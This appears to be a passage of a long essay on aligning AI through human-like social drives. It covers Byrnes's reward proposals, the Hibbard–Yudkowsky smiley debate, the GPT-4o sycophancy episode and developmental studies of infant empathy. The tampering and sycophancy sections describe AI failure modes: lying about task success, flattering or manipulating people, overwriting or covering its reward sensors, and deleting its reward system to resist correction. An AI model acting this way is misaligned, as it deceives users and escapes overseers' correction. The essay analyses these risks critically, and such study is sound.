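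Byrnes argues for these brief simulations partly on the grounds that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That is a good reason to investigate the idea but a weak reason to believe it. His detectors respond only to how people look, sound, feel and smell, but in developmental studies infants also respond to whether something answers them, even if it is a remote-controlled car. Perhaps the brain also has a detector for this responsiveness that can switch on the flag. If so, machines that reply promptly could trigger human social instincts without having a face.

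### Building the drives into a machine

Byrnes has found the theory harder to apply than to develop. The 2025 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*, compares his year of neuroscience to speeding down a street, and the following year's work on AI to wading through deep mud. *My AGI safety research* (2026) retains the belief on which he based the project, that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

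*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a scenario in which programmers have already built a highly capable machine with an algorithm of this kind. The machine is indifferent to people, and the programmers ask what reward function to give it. The paper argues that this situation would probably end in human extinction and looks for the plan with the best chance of avoiding that. It proposes leaving out the rewards for harming enemies and trying to reproduce Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which would take three steps.

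The machine first needs concepts of human emotions that something outside its learned model can identify. Byrnes considers three ways to provide them:

- **Copy the brain.** The machine has emotions like ours, learns concepts of them from its own states, and uses trained predictors to label the concepts.
- **Find the concepts afterwards.** The machine watches people, perhaps on YouTube, and forms concepts of emotion because they help it predict what people will do. Programmers then search the trained model for these concepts and label them.
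- **Write the concepts by hand.** Programmers build this part of the model themselves.

He leans towards finding the concepts after the machine has learned them. Writing them by hand seems unworkable to him, because specifying how each emotion relates to faces, voices and situations is much harder than listing the emotions, and the machine would have to learn those relations anyway. The drawback of copying the brain is that a machine with no internal state corresponding to embarrassment would have nothing from which to learn to recognise embarrassment in others.

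Finding the concepts afterwards avoids that difficulty, but the machine will keep learning after the programmers label them. A pattern that represented distress in January might represent something slightly different by June, and the reward would still follow the old label. All three approaches would also benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which does not exist. Byrnes isn't sure whether the fragments researchers have are good enough.

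The second step is to make the machine use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. The only plausible method Byrnes sees is to follow the brain, with detectors for faces and speech that direct the machine's attention to a person and to what that person might be feeling. Engineers can already build such detectors with ordinary machine learning. He would also make it somewhat rewarding to attend to people, as he thinks it is for humans. He is inclined to tune the detectors to people and not to animals, because the machine would take account of what people want, and most people want animals to be treated well, at least when this requires no sacrifice from them. How widely the machine's concern would spread is a separate problem.

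The last step is to make thoughts about people's feelings trigger reward. Videos could provide experience for Sympathy Reward, since the machine can see that a stranger on the screen is happy or in pain, but not for Approval Reward, because the stranger isn't thinking about the machine. Byrnes therefore wants it to talk with live people as well. Someone might give it a problem, watch it find the answer and say "great!" Unlike parents of teenagers, the designers could decide whose approval counts, using a program that recognises individuals.

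Byrnes's design looks similar to training a chatbot on ratings, but its reward depends on the machine's estimate of what a person feels, so it could also reward or penalise the machine for a plan it is only considering. If the machine predicted that a plan would hurt someone, it might abandon the plan before anyone was hurt.

Byrnes wants both rewards because he fears that a powerful machine with Sympathy Reward alone would try to maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to a table and giving them heroin. Approval Reward should counter this by making the machine want to respect people's preferences and take pride in how it behaves. He doesn't know how strong each reward should be.

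It is also unclear which qualities the machine would take pride in. Byrnes describes two ways in which a man called Bob might become proud of his knowledge of wine. On the *person-first* path, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he becomes one to win their approval. On the *desire-first* path, Bob starts out loving wine. He admires other people who love it, and becomes proud of sharing that quality with them.

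The person-first path is risky for a machine. Suppose its designers reward it with the approval of someone who values honesty. Being honest and seeming honest will usually earn the same approval, just as a red cross satisfies both a learner that wants crosses and one that wants red things. Byrnes expects the machine to learn to seem honest first, because how it comes across immediately affects people's reactions.

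He is more hopeful about the desire-first path. A machine that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He believes he came to care so much about honesty in this way, and acknowledges that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. He also wonders whether such a convoluted plan would survive new technologies and a machine's ability to modify itself.

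How admiring others leads to being proud of oneself is still unclear. Byrnes once attributed it to the mistaken belief that other people share our tastes, so that a wine collector would assume his collection impresses everyone. He now suspects that thoughts about other people and thoughts about oneself interfere with each other. Which explanation is right could determine whether the approach works in a machine, because an intelligent machine would soon correct a mistaken belief and might then lose its pride in being honest.

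## Ways a learner can satisfy social cues without serving people

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a much simpler plan twenty-five years before Byrnes described his. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposes machines whose innate emotion is love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not.

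Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people to raise the average, and that one rewarded for being with people might force itself on those who wanted to be alone. To avoid the second problem, he suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it. However, a machine could earn that reward by making people lonely as well as by being good company.

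Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued with Hibbard about the idea for years on public mailing lists. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, which learning connects to a rich understanding of the mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

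Hibbard's answer shows that a learner can come to care about a person and not just the sound that triggers the reward. It doesn't show that a machine would, because Hibbard had many other drives and no way to make a convincing doll.

The best-known version of the dispute dates from 2006, when Yudkowsky, in a draft book chapter, used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, since a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

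In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. The machine will distinguish a smiley from a face, but its reward detector may still count both as smiles. Training examples alone can't settle what the detector counts as a smile. There are 512 possible black-and-white pictures three pixels wide and three high, so there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. After an engineer has labelled 100 pictures, 2⁴¹² ways still fit every label. Which one the detector uses depends on how it generalises, and it may not be the one the engineer intended.

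Yudkowsky was right that knowing a stimulus is fake need not stop it from being rewarding. People know that a sweetener contains no sugar and still enjoy the taste. But a machine would fill the galaxy with smileys only if it pursued whatever sets off its detector, rather than the real smiles that came before its rewards in training.

By 2004 Hibbard wanted the detectors to keep learning, and in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) he repudiated the permanent wiring. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he admitted a different mistake, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the smiley argument moot. Better face recognition cannot solve this problem, because the people are real and really are satisfied.

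### Fake people and flattered ones

Suppose a household robot gets 1 point for every smiling face it sees. Its designers trained its smile detector on recordings of visitors, so every smile in the training data belonged to a person. When the robot turns towards a poster of twenty smiling people, it gets 20 points. Learning reinforces the actions that led to this reward, so the robot later spends more time in front of the poster. If it can plan, it may order more posters. Small faces give it more reward than large ones because more fit in view, which is also why the faces in Yudkowsky's example are tiny.

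A better detector can fix the poster problem, but the robot can also get real smiles from real people by bad means. Consider an assistant that completes 60% of its tasks. Its reward is 1 when the user is pleased, 0 when the user is disappointed and −1 when the user catches it lying. If it reports its failures honestly, it averages 0.6. If it always claims success and users notice one lie in ten, it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92. Honest reporting averages more only if users catch more than half of the lies. A few mistaken claims of success that go unnoticed are enough to start the habit of lying, even if the assistant did not set out to deceive anyone.

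A learner can also earn social reward through flattery or pressure. For example, a machine rewarded for company can make people feel guilty about leaving. In extreme cases, the machine changes the people themselves. *Magical Categories* describes a machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The error that Hibbard admitted in 2012 is a milder version, in which the machine changes what people want until they are easy to please.

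### Tampering and mistaken goals

A machine's reward is a number that physical equipment computes. For example, a camera takes a picture, a program scores it, and the score goes into memory. A machine that understands this can cover the lens with a photograph, edit the program or overwrite the number. Once it has done so, learning raises the value it assigns to doing so again. It then no longer needs people to get reward, though they could still threaten that reward by interfering with the equipment.

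A learner that had come to value people's smiles might reject tampering with its reward, as some people reject addictive drugs because of the values they have now. But if it first tampered by accident while exploring, it would be in the position of someone who has already taken the drug.

A learner might also tamper with its reward system by deleting it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, argued that a simple reinforcement learner able to rewrite itself would do this, because further rewards could change its goals, and a learner with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. It would then keep its current goals, mistakes included, and a person's frown could no longer change them.

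A robot may also learn the wrong goal during training. Suppose people smiled at it only when it handed them a cup of tea. "Make people smile" and "hand people cups" would then earn the same reward, and the robot may learn to value the second. In a real home, it would then hand tea to people who are asleep. A robot that collects posters or tells lies is rewarded for doing so, but this one is not, because its detector correctly detects no smile. The missing reward will gradually correct the robot if it is still learning, but if its training has ended, it will keep handing out tea, like the game player that ran past the coin.

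Testing a weak machine may not reveal any of these problems. A machine whose goal is smiles behaves just like one whose goal is human happiness, as long as pleasing people is the only way it can get smiles. In a published chapter quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Yudkowsky predicts that the machine will appear to work well during development and fail catastrophically once it is smarter than its programmers. Nobody has seen a failure on that scale, but systems in everyday use already win real approval by bad means.

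### An update that pleased its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

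In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that the ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

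OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence about cause, because its researchers varied the weight on hearts and found that helpfulness fell as the weight rose.

OpenAI missed the problem before release. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company followed the users' judgement. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it.

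### Sycophancy in newer models

To detect flattery, researchers need a standard other than the opinion of the person being flattered. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues used other people's judgement in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, collects the main figures. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared the answers with what people had said. People endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 88% of the time. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of some 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where readers had mostly blamed the writer.

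In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. This is the strongest evidence that user ratings can reward sycophancy, because people preferred the adviser that made them less likely to make peace.

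The models in that study are older than those now in use, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Anthropic's automated audit scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning less of it. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 investigations and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. But Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of the known weaknesses of language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy had grown.

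These results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counts unrequested and excessive praise, agreement or apology, and a model could avoid all of these while still siding with whoever is telling the story.

A cleverer test gives a model the same quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably agreeing with whoever asks, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with such pairs and a separate set of 1,000 prompts. As its title indicates, the results depend on whether researchers use a model through the chat app or the programming interface (API). A single score therefore can't describe a model's sycophancy, and API tests may not show what ordinary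 users get.

*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature*, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Rewarding a machine for making people feel good will probably cause some of the same problems.

### Better detectors

*Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes Hibbard's 2004 design, which has two parts that learn together. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and gets reward when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to behave, and gets reward when the first detects happiness. If the household robot started to collect posters, its owners could tell it that posters are not people, and the first part would improve.

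This works while mistakes are small and people can still correct them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. But agreement is another social cue, and a machine can fake it too. In his reply *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" The design also counts votes from any imitations the machine mistakes for people. If it recognises ten people and eleven convincing imitations, the imitations have a majority on who counts as a person.

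Correction can also come too late. In an earlier email, also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) points out that a weak machine can't build a galaxy of smileys, so nobody can teach it that these don't count. By the time it can build them, the smileys outnumber the frowns of people who object. Continued learning also does little to prevent flattery, because the flattered person sincerely approves.

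Requiring several cues together stops simple fakes such as the looped video. Suppose three detectors each mistake one object in ten for a person. If their errors are independent, only one object in a thousand passes all three. A learner is then unlikely to find such an object by accident, but it could easily find one by searching, since a thousand of every million objects would pass and it needs only one. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an animated face can smile, talk and reply at once.

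Extra cues help more if the learner can't produce them all by the same trick. Hibbard suggested in 2001 that machines should also value predictions of people's health and wealth, and flattery improves neither. OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have provided a similar check on flattery until the company reduced its influence. Another useful signal is the opinion of someone the machine isn't trying to please, such as an expert tester or the other person in a quarrel. A machine could learn to flatter them too, but it would then have to satisfy people who want different things.

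### Rewarding what the learner believes

In Byrnes's plan, the reward depends on the robot's estimate of what a person feels. If the robot recognizes that a poster is only paper, and its reward reflects this, the poster produces no reward.

Hibbard reached a similar idea by a mathematical route. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, takes up an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that reinforcement learners will alter their own observations to get more reward. His remedy is to calculate the value of a situation from the machine's model of the world:

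value = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × value of the state)

Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance to Ann being content, which is worth 1, and a 20% chance to her being miserable, which is worth 0, so the situation is worth 0.8. If the machine covers its camera with a photograph of a smiling Ann, its estimate of how she is doesn't change, because the photograph has no effect on her. The value stays at 0.8, and the machine can no longer find out how she is. Hibbard notes that this reason to keep looking exists only in an uncertain world, since a machine that could predict everything would have no need to watch.

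This defence makes tampering with the camera pointless, but the machine could still tamper with the part that calculates the value. It also doesn't solve the classification problem, because classification now depends on the machine's own concepts instead of the detector. If the machine's concept of a "content person" includes animated faces, it will be rewarded for those too. A reward for beliefs can also encourage a learner to avoid bad news, as people do when they leave a letter unopened.

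Flattery and manipulation need a separate solution, because the machine may correctly believe that Ann is delighted. Hibbard proposes judging each possible future by the values people have now. Suppose the machine could either drug Ann or help her find work. She would rate her life at 1 if drugged and at 0.7 with a job, so a machine that goes by her future ratings will choose the drug. But if Ann today rates the drugged life at 0.1 and the life with a job at 0.7, a machine that goes by her present values will help her find work. Hibbard's machine also counts only the people alive at the start, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

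The best proposed defence against a machine changing people to suit itself is also the hardest to build. One machine would only observe people, while separate, safe AIs talked to them, until it had a model of what each person values. A second machine would then have simulations of these people explore and rate possible futures. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, acknowledges that nobody could run the necessary calculations in practice.

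People also change their minds for good reasons, and a machine tied forever to their old values would serve them poorly. Hibbard therefore has the machine relearn their values regularly, but the relearned values will reflect any influence the machine has already had. For example, someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for a year may come to value agreement, and the chatbot would then learn this as one of their values.

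### Limiting the reward

A learner that can collect unlimited reward always has a reason to make one more smiling face. A set point for social contact, like the one mice seem to have, removes that reason. Hibbard's 2012 design also has a limit, because it scores a future by averaging ratings between 0 and 1 over a fixed list of people, so the score can never exceed 1.

He also passes each rating through a curve that flattens towards the top, so that improvements count for more when someone is badly off. With a square root, for example, raising a person's rating from 0.04 to 0.25 adds 0.30 to their score, while an equal rise from 0.64 to 0.85 adds only 0.12. The machine therefore does best by helping the unhappiest people first, which a simple count of smiles would not encourage.

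Limiting the social reward makes extreme plans less appealing but doesn't make good plans more appealing than bad ones. If a single animated face gives a robot the maximum reward, the robot has no reason to fill the house with animated faces, but it also has no reason to visit its owner. A limit doesn't always remove the incentive to do more, since a machine that is 99% sure it has reached the maximum can still raise its expected reward by becoming 99.9% sure.

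Limits also do little to prevent flattery, because a flatterer needs only the ordinary approval that an honest assistant would also get. In Meta's experiment, even the smaller weight on hearts made the chatbot somewhat less helpful.

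## Whether seeking attention develops into caring for others

A machine that never cheated to get its social reward could still fail to care about the people who provide it. A baby who cries at night wants its mother to come and doesn't consider how tired she is. The strong form of the proposal therefore needs some reason to think that a drive to seek care leads to a drive to give it.

Most children come to care about other people. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 22 of 24 toddlers aged 18 months helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, for instance by handing back a clothes peg he had dropped. In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The children's pupils narrowed once the adult got help, whether the child or somebody else gave it. A child who only wanted credit for helping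 should not have relaxed when somebody else helped, so the result looks more like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward than a wish for approval.

These experiments show that concern appears early, but not where it comes from. Infants who enjoy company may learn what other people feel and come to care about them as a result. Or concern may depend on a separate drive that matures later and uses what the infant has learned. If an engineer gave a machine only the infant's enjoyment of company, concern could develop under the first explanation, but under the second the machine would understand people without caring about them.

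### Face preference and later callousness

If concern grows out of an early interest in people, babies who are less interested in people should tend to become less caring children. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, tested this with 213 children of first-time mothers in north-west England. They measured *callous-unemotional traits*, which include a lack of guilt and little response to other people's distress. Psychologists regard these traits as a possible childhood precursor of psychopathy.

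When the babies were about five weeks old, an examiner held each one on her lap and moved her own face slowly from side to side, then did the same with a red ball, keeping her face out of sight. She rated how well the baby followed the face and the ball. Two and a half years later, parents answered questions such as whether the child seemed unconcerned about others' feelings, tried to help when someone was hurt, or was cruel to animals.

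Babies who followed the face better than the ball had lower callous-unemotional scores as toddlers. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for poverty, smoking in pregnancy, the mother's antisocial traits and the length of the pregnancy, but it was too weak to predict how a particular baby will turn out. Babies one standard deviation apart in face preference differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in later callousness, so the preference accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between children.

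It is also unclear whether the babies with higher callousness scores lacked interest in people. Following the ball well predicted higher callousness, and this link was about as strong as the one between following the face well and lower callousness. The result may therefore reflect an unusual interest in objects. The examiner compared only one face with one ball, and the ratings can't show whether the babies were looking at her eyes.

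Bedford and colleagues also tested whether babies become caring by learning from a responsive mother. If they do, her sensitivity should do more good when the baby looks at faces. The researchers rated mothers' sensitivity during 15 minutes of play when the babies were about seven months old and found no such interaction, though 213 children may be too few to detect one. A later study of different children, *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* (Bedford, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), found no overall link between how much six-month-olds looked at their mothers and callous behaviour at age seven. A link appeared only among children whose mothers were less sensitive, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if babies learned to care from responsive mothers.

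Another explanation is that early face-following and later concern share a cause. The 2015 paper suggests that this cause is the amygdala, a brain region that helps direct newborns' eyes to faces and later helps recognise fear. Some evidence does point to attention itself. Children with callous-unemotional traits are poor at recognising frightened faces, but they do as well as other children when told to look at the eyes. However, the instruction may not make them care that someone is afraid.

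### Autism and the desire for company

Autism offers another way to separate interest in company from concern for others. In *The social motivation theory of autism* (2012), Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life. An infant who finds faces and voices less rewarding would spend less time attending to them, and so have less chance to learn to read people. Many psychologists had assumed the reverse, that autistic people have trouble understanding others and lose interest as a result.

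In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019), Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar disputed the premise that autistic people lack social interest. They examined four behaviours that psychologists often read as a sign of this: little eye contact, little pointing, repetitive movements and repeating other people's words. Each has other explanations. Some autistic people say eye contact is painful, or that they listen better when they look away, and some repeat a phrase to try to join a conversation. Many say they want friends. Jaswal and Akhtar added that parents and teachers who think a child is uninterested may spend less time with the child, who then has fewer chances to show interest.

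Their evidence relies heavily on testimony from people who can describe their experience, who may not represent young children or autistic people with little speech. But the criticism is serious for anyone who infers reward from where a person looks, because the lack of a bias toward looking at people doesn't show indifference to them.

Experiments that let children choose what happens come closer to measuring reward. In *Simulating interaction*, Vernetti, Senju and colleagues (2017) tested 118 toddlers aged about two. Most had an autistic older sibling and so were more likely to be autistic themselves. At three, 14 received an autism diagnosis. In the main task, pictures of a woman and a metal toy appeared side by side. If the toddler looked at the woman first, she turned, smiled and said "hello"; if the toddler looked at the toy first, it spun and played music.

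The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the woman, although the social motivation theory predicts that the autistic toddlers would choose her less often than the others. The autistic toddlers also looked at the woman for longer than at the toy, and smiled at her more. They smiled at her more often than the other children with autistic siblings did.

The experiment had only 14 autistic children, and usable recordings of smiles from ten of them, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The autistic group on its own did not choose the woman reliably more often than chance, though the other groups did. The result also does not extend to every autistic child. In an earlier experiment, autistic two-year-olds looked less than other children at videos of children playing and more at moving shapes. However, the autistic children also scored lower on a test of general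 development, and the children could not control what they saw.

Another task suggests that people's predictability may be what matters. The toddlers could look at a woman who always said "hello" or at one who might say "hello", say "good job" or smile silently. The other groups looked more often at the woman whose response varied, while the autistic toddlers showed no preference. Vernetti and colleagues had tested the idea that autistic people rely less on past experience to predict events, which would make people more demanding than toys because people greet others in many ways. The results only partly support this idea, because the autistic toddlers did not prefer the predictable woman either.

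Even if the social motivation theory is right that autistic people find company less rewarding, they may not care less about others. In 2010, Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what other people were thinking but reported normal concern for people's feelings, while the boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what people were thinking but reported less concern. Bedford and colleagues report that infants later diagnosed with autism tend to look at faces at least as much as other infants do. Interest in company, skill at reading people and concern for them evidently don't always occur together, so an engineer who builds one can't count on getting the others.

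### Children raised in institutions

The care children receive also affects how they treat other people. Many children who spent their early years in understaffed orphanages are *indiscriminately friendly*. They approach strangers, seek attention from them and may walk off with them, often without checking where their usual carer is. Some of the Romanian children whom British families adopted in the early 1990s still behaved similarly as young adults, mainly those who had spent more than six months in an institution.

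These children plainly want attention, but they are less choosy than other children about who gives it. A machine with a fixed reward for faces, voices and replies might behave the same way, since any face would trigger the reward.

The best evidence on whether early care affects concern for others comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. Starting in 2001, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 children living in Romanian institutions, aged six to 31 months, to foster families. Random assignment matters because adoptive families may otherwise pick the healthiest or most sociable children. In 2015, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than children who never had. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than those who had stayed in institutions.

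Because children were chosen at random for foster care, the care itself probably made the difference. But a foster family provides food, toys, conversation and a stable home as well as affection. The benefit was linked to how well carers responded when a child was distressed, not to their general warmth. This link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign responsive carers at random within the foster group. The benefit also appeared only in boys, whereas in the English study, after adjustment for other factors, a mother's sensitivity predicted less callousness only in girls. One study had about a hundred children of each sex and the other had fewer, so either pattern could be due to chance.

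The Romanian findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that concern for others matures whatever happens to the child. They fit an innate drive that develops only with responsive care, as affection seems to in monkeys and mice. They also fit the idea that children learn concern from people who show it to them. On either account, writing a liking for people into the reward function would not be enough to produce concern for them.

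### Helpers and hinderers

A famous experiment seemed to show that concern for others begins well before children can help anyone. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) had infants watch a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape, the helper, pushed it up from below, and in others a third shape, the hinderer, pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the infants both shapes, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants had no such preference when the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down, so a liking for upward movement could not explain their choice.

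Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) offered a simpler explanation. The climber in the original show bounced when it reached the top, which infants may have enjoyed. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes did not point up the hill in the new version, so infants might not have understood what it was trying to do. Other laboratories got mixed results. A 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated that about two in three infants choose the character who behaves well.

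ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together, then ran a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports results from 37 laboratories on five continents, which registered their methods in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. About 49% of the infants who saw the climber chose the helper, and 56% of those who saw a lifeless object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

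Chance is unlikely to explain this failure. If two-thirds of infants preferred the helper, a sample of 200 would almost never produce a figure as low as 49%. The paper concludes that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, develops later, or does not exist. Differences in method might also explain the result. Infants in the large study watched the events on a screen instead of a live puppet show, and researchers had to exclude nearly half of those they tested. The result applies only to the hill scene, so infants might still prefer helpers in other scenes, though the experiments that suggest this are mostly small.

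A preference for helpers would in any case be a modest step towards concern for others, since infants who reached for the helper might have picked the shape more likely to be useful to them. The experiment was exciting because infants seemed to respond to how one character treated another when the infants themselves had nothing to gain. Without it, the evidence that infants mind what happens to others is much weaker for the first year than for the second, when toddlers start to pick up dropped pegs for people.

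### Copying the mother

If it is this uncertain whether an infant's drives develop into concern for others, engineers could copy the carer instead, as Geoffrey Hinton proposes to do by giving AI maternal instincts. He argues that any capable AI that pursues goals will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help with almost any goal, and that people will not be able to dominate a system much more intelligent than they are. Hinton told the Las Vegas conference that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

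He has since repeated the idea in several interviews. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. Presumably he means that nobody will be able to dismiss a superintelligent machine, so it should care about us.

In 2025, Hinton argued that such a machine would not remove its own instinct, just as a mother who could switch off her love for her baby would not want to, because the baby might then die. By the same reasoning, the machine would also keep a mistaken instinct, as Yudkowsky's self-rewriting learner would. By October 2026, Hinton was less settled on the matter. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that, at a science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could create a protective instinct that would survive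 in a system able to rewrite its own code. He was still convinced that they need one, and told *The Telegraph* there that "we're toast" unless AI systems really care about people.

Starting from the mother avoids having to turn care-seeking into care-giving, but "controlled by her baby" overstates the baby's power. A baby can make its mother get up in the night, but it can't choose its own bedtime or refuse a vaccination, and we would think badly of a mother who let it. Adults expect to make their own decisions, including bad ones about smoking, mountaineering or whom to marry. A machine that loved adults as a mother loves a baby might overrule them on all of these decisions to protect their health.

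According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton has also warned that a superintelligent AI could control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. A manipulative adult and a loving mother have the same power over the child and may use the same sweets, so how the child is treated depends on what the adult wants. Children eventually grow up, which limits how long even an overbearing parent can control them, but people would presumably never outgrow a machine that kept getting more intelligent.

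Mothers also care about particular children. A mother may spend money on her child's piano lessons when the same money could have saved a stranger's life, and few people blame her. A machine that served everybody would need concern as strong as hers but not limited to particular people. If it became attached to one owner or one company, it might protect them even when doing so harmed everyone else.

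### Growing a caring drive in simulation

One proposal for building an instinct to care for others, which AI safety researchers have debated online, is to develop something like it in simulation and then study how it works. The proposal is based on the observation that many animals reliably redirect their efforts towards a weaker creature after giving birth, even in places very unlike those in which they evolved, as stray cats do in cities. If researchers could find the mechanism in an animal as simple as a cat, or in a neural network of similar ability, they might be able to direct it towards people.

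The experiment would begin with learners that get reward for surviving in a varied virtual world. Later, a small, slow, fragile "baby" appears next to one of them. From then on, this "mother" gets reward only while the baby is alive, and the baby gradually becomes faster and stronger. If the mother starts to protect the baby in ways that keep working in unfamiliar worlds, the researchers would look for the parts of its network responsible and try to find out what makes it recognise the baby, how to change the target of its care, and what makes it stop caring. Then they would rebuild the mechanism from scratch to avoid copying any hidden goals.

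Designers who copy parental care from animals would have to leave out some parts of it. Animals often abandon weak offspring when food is short, because evolution favours parents that save their efforts for young more likely to survive. A machine with the same tendency might give up on people when they became too much trouble. The proposal would give each simulated mother only one baby in its life, so that abandoning the baby is never an advantage and the tendency has no reason to develop.

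The proposal rewards the mother for the baby's survival, in the hope that a general wish for the baby to do well will be easier to learn than a separate rule for every danger. But a baby can survive without doing well. Suppose a baby that roams freely has a 1% chance of dying each minute, and one shut in an empty room has a 0.1% chance. The first will live for 100 minutes on average and the second for 1,000, so the mother gets ten times as much reward for confining the baby. The proposal's example of clever care is a mother that keeps babies in an enclosed nursery and guards the only entrance. Its supporters might call this intelligent protection for a baby, but few adults would want to be confined in this way.

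Critics have also questioned whether parents have a single caring drive. Parents may instead have a few simple likes and dislikes: a crying baby is unpleasant to hear, a happy one is pleasant to look at, and one's own baby smells good. Their other behaviour, such as saving for university, may come from their culture and a general ability to sympathise with people. Ways of raising children do vary greatly between cultures. If the critics are right, copying only the responses specific to babies would produce a machine that likes smiling faces and dislikes crying, and designers would again face the problem of the poster of twenty smiling people.

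Substitutes can also satisfy a drive to care for others. Many people satisfy some of their wish to look after something small with a cat or a dog, which costs less than a child and never outgrows the need for care. Breeders have made some dogs look more like babies, with flatter faces and larger eyes. Loving owners also have their pets neutered, which the pets probably wouldn't choose. A powerful machine could go much further by designing something easier and more rewarding to care for than a human being, and it might prefer to look after that instead.

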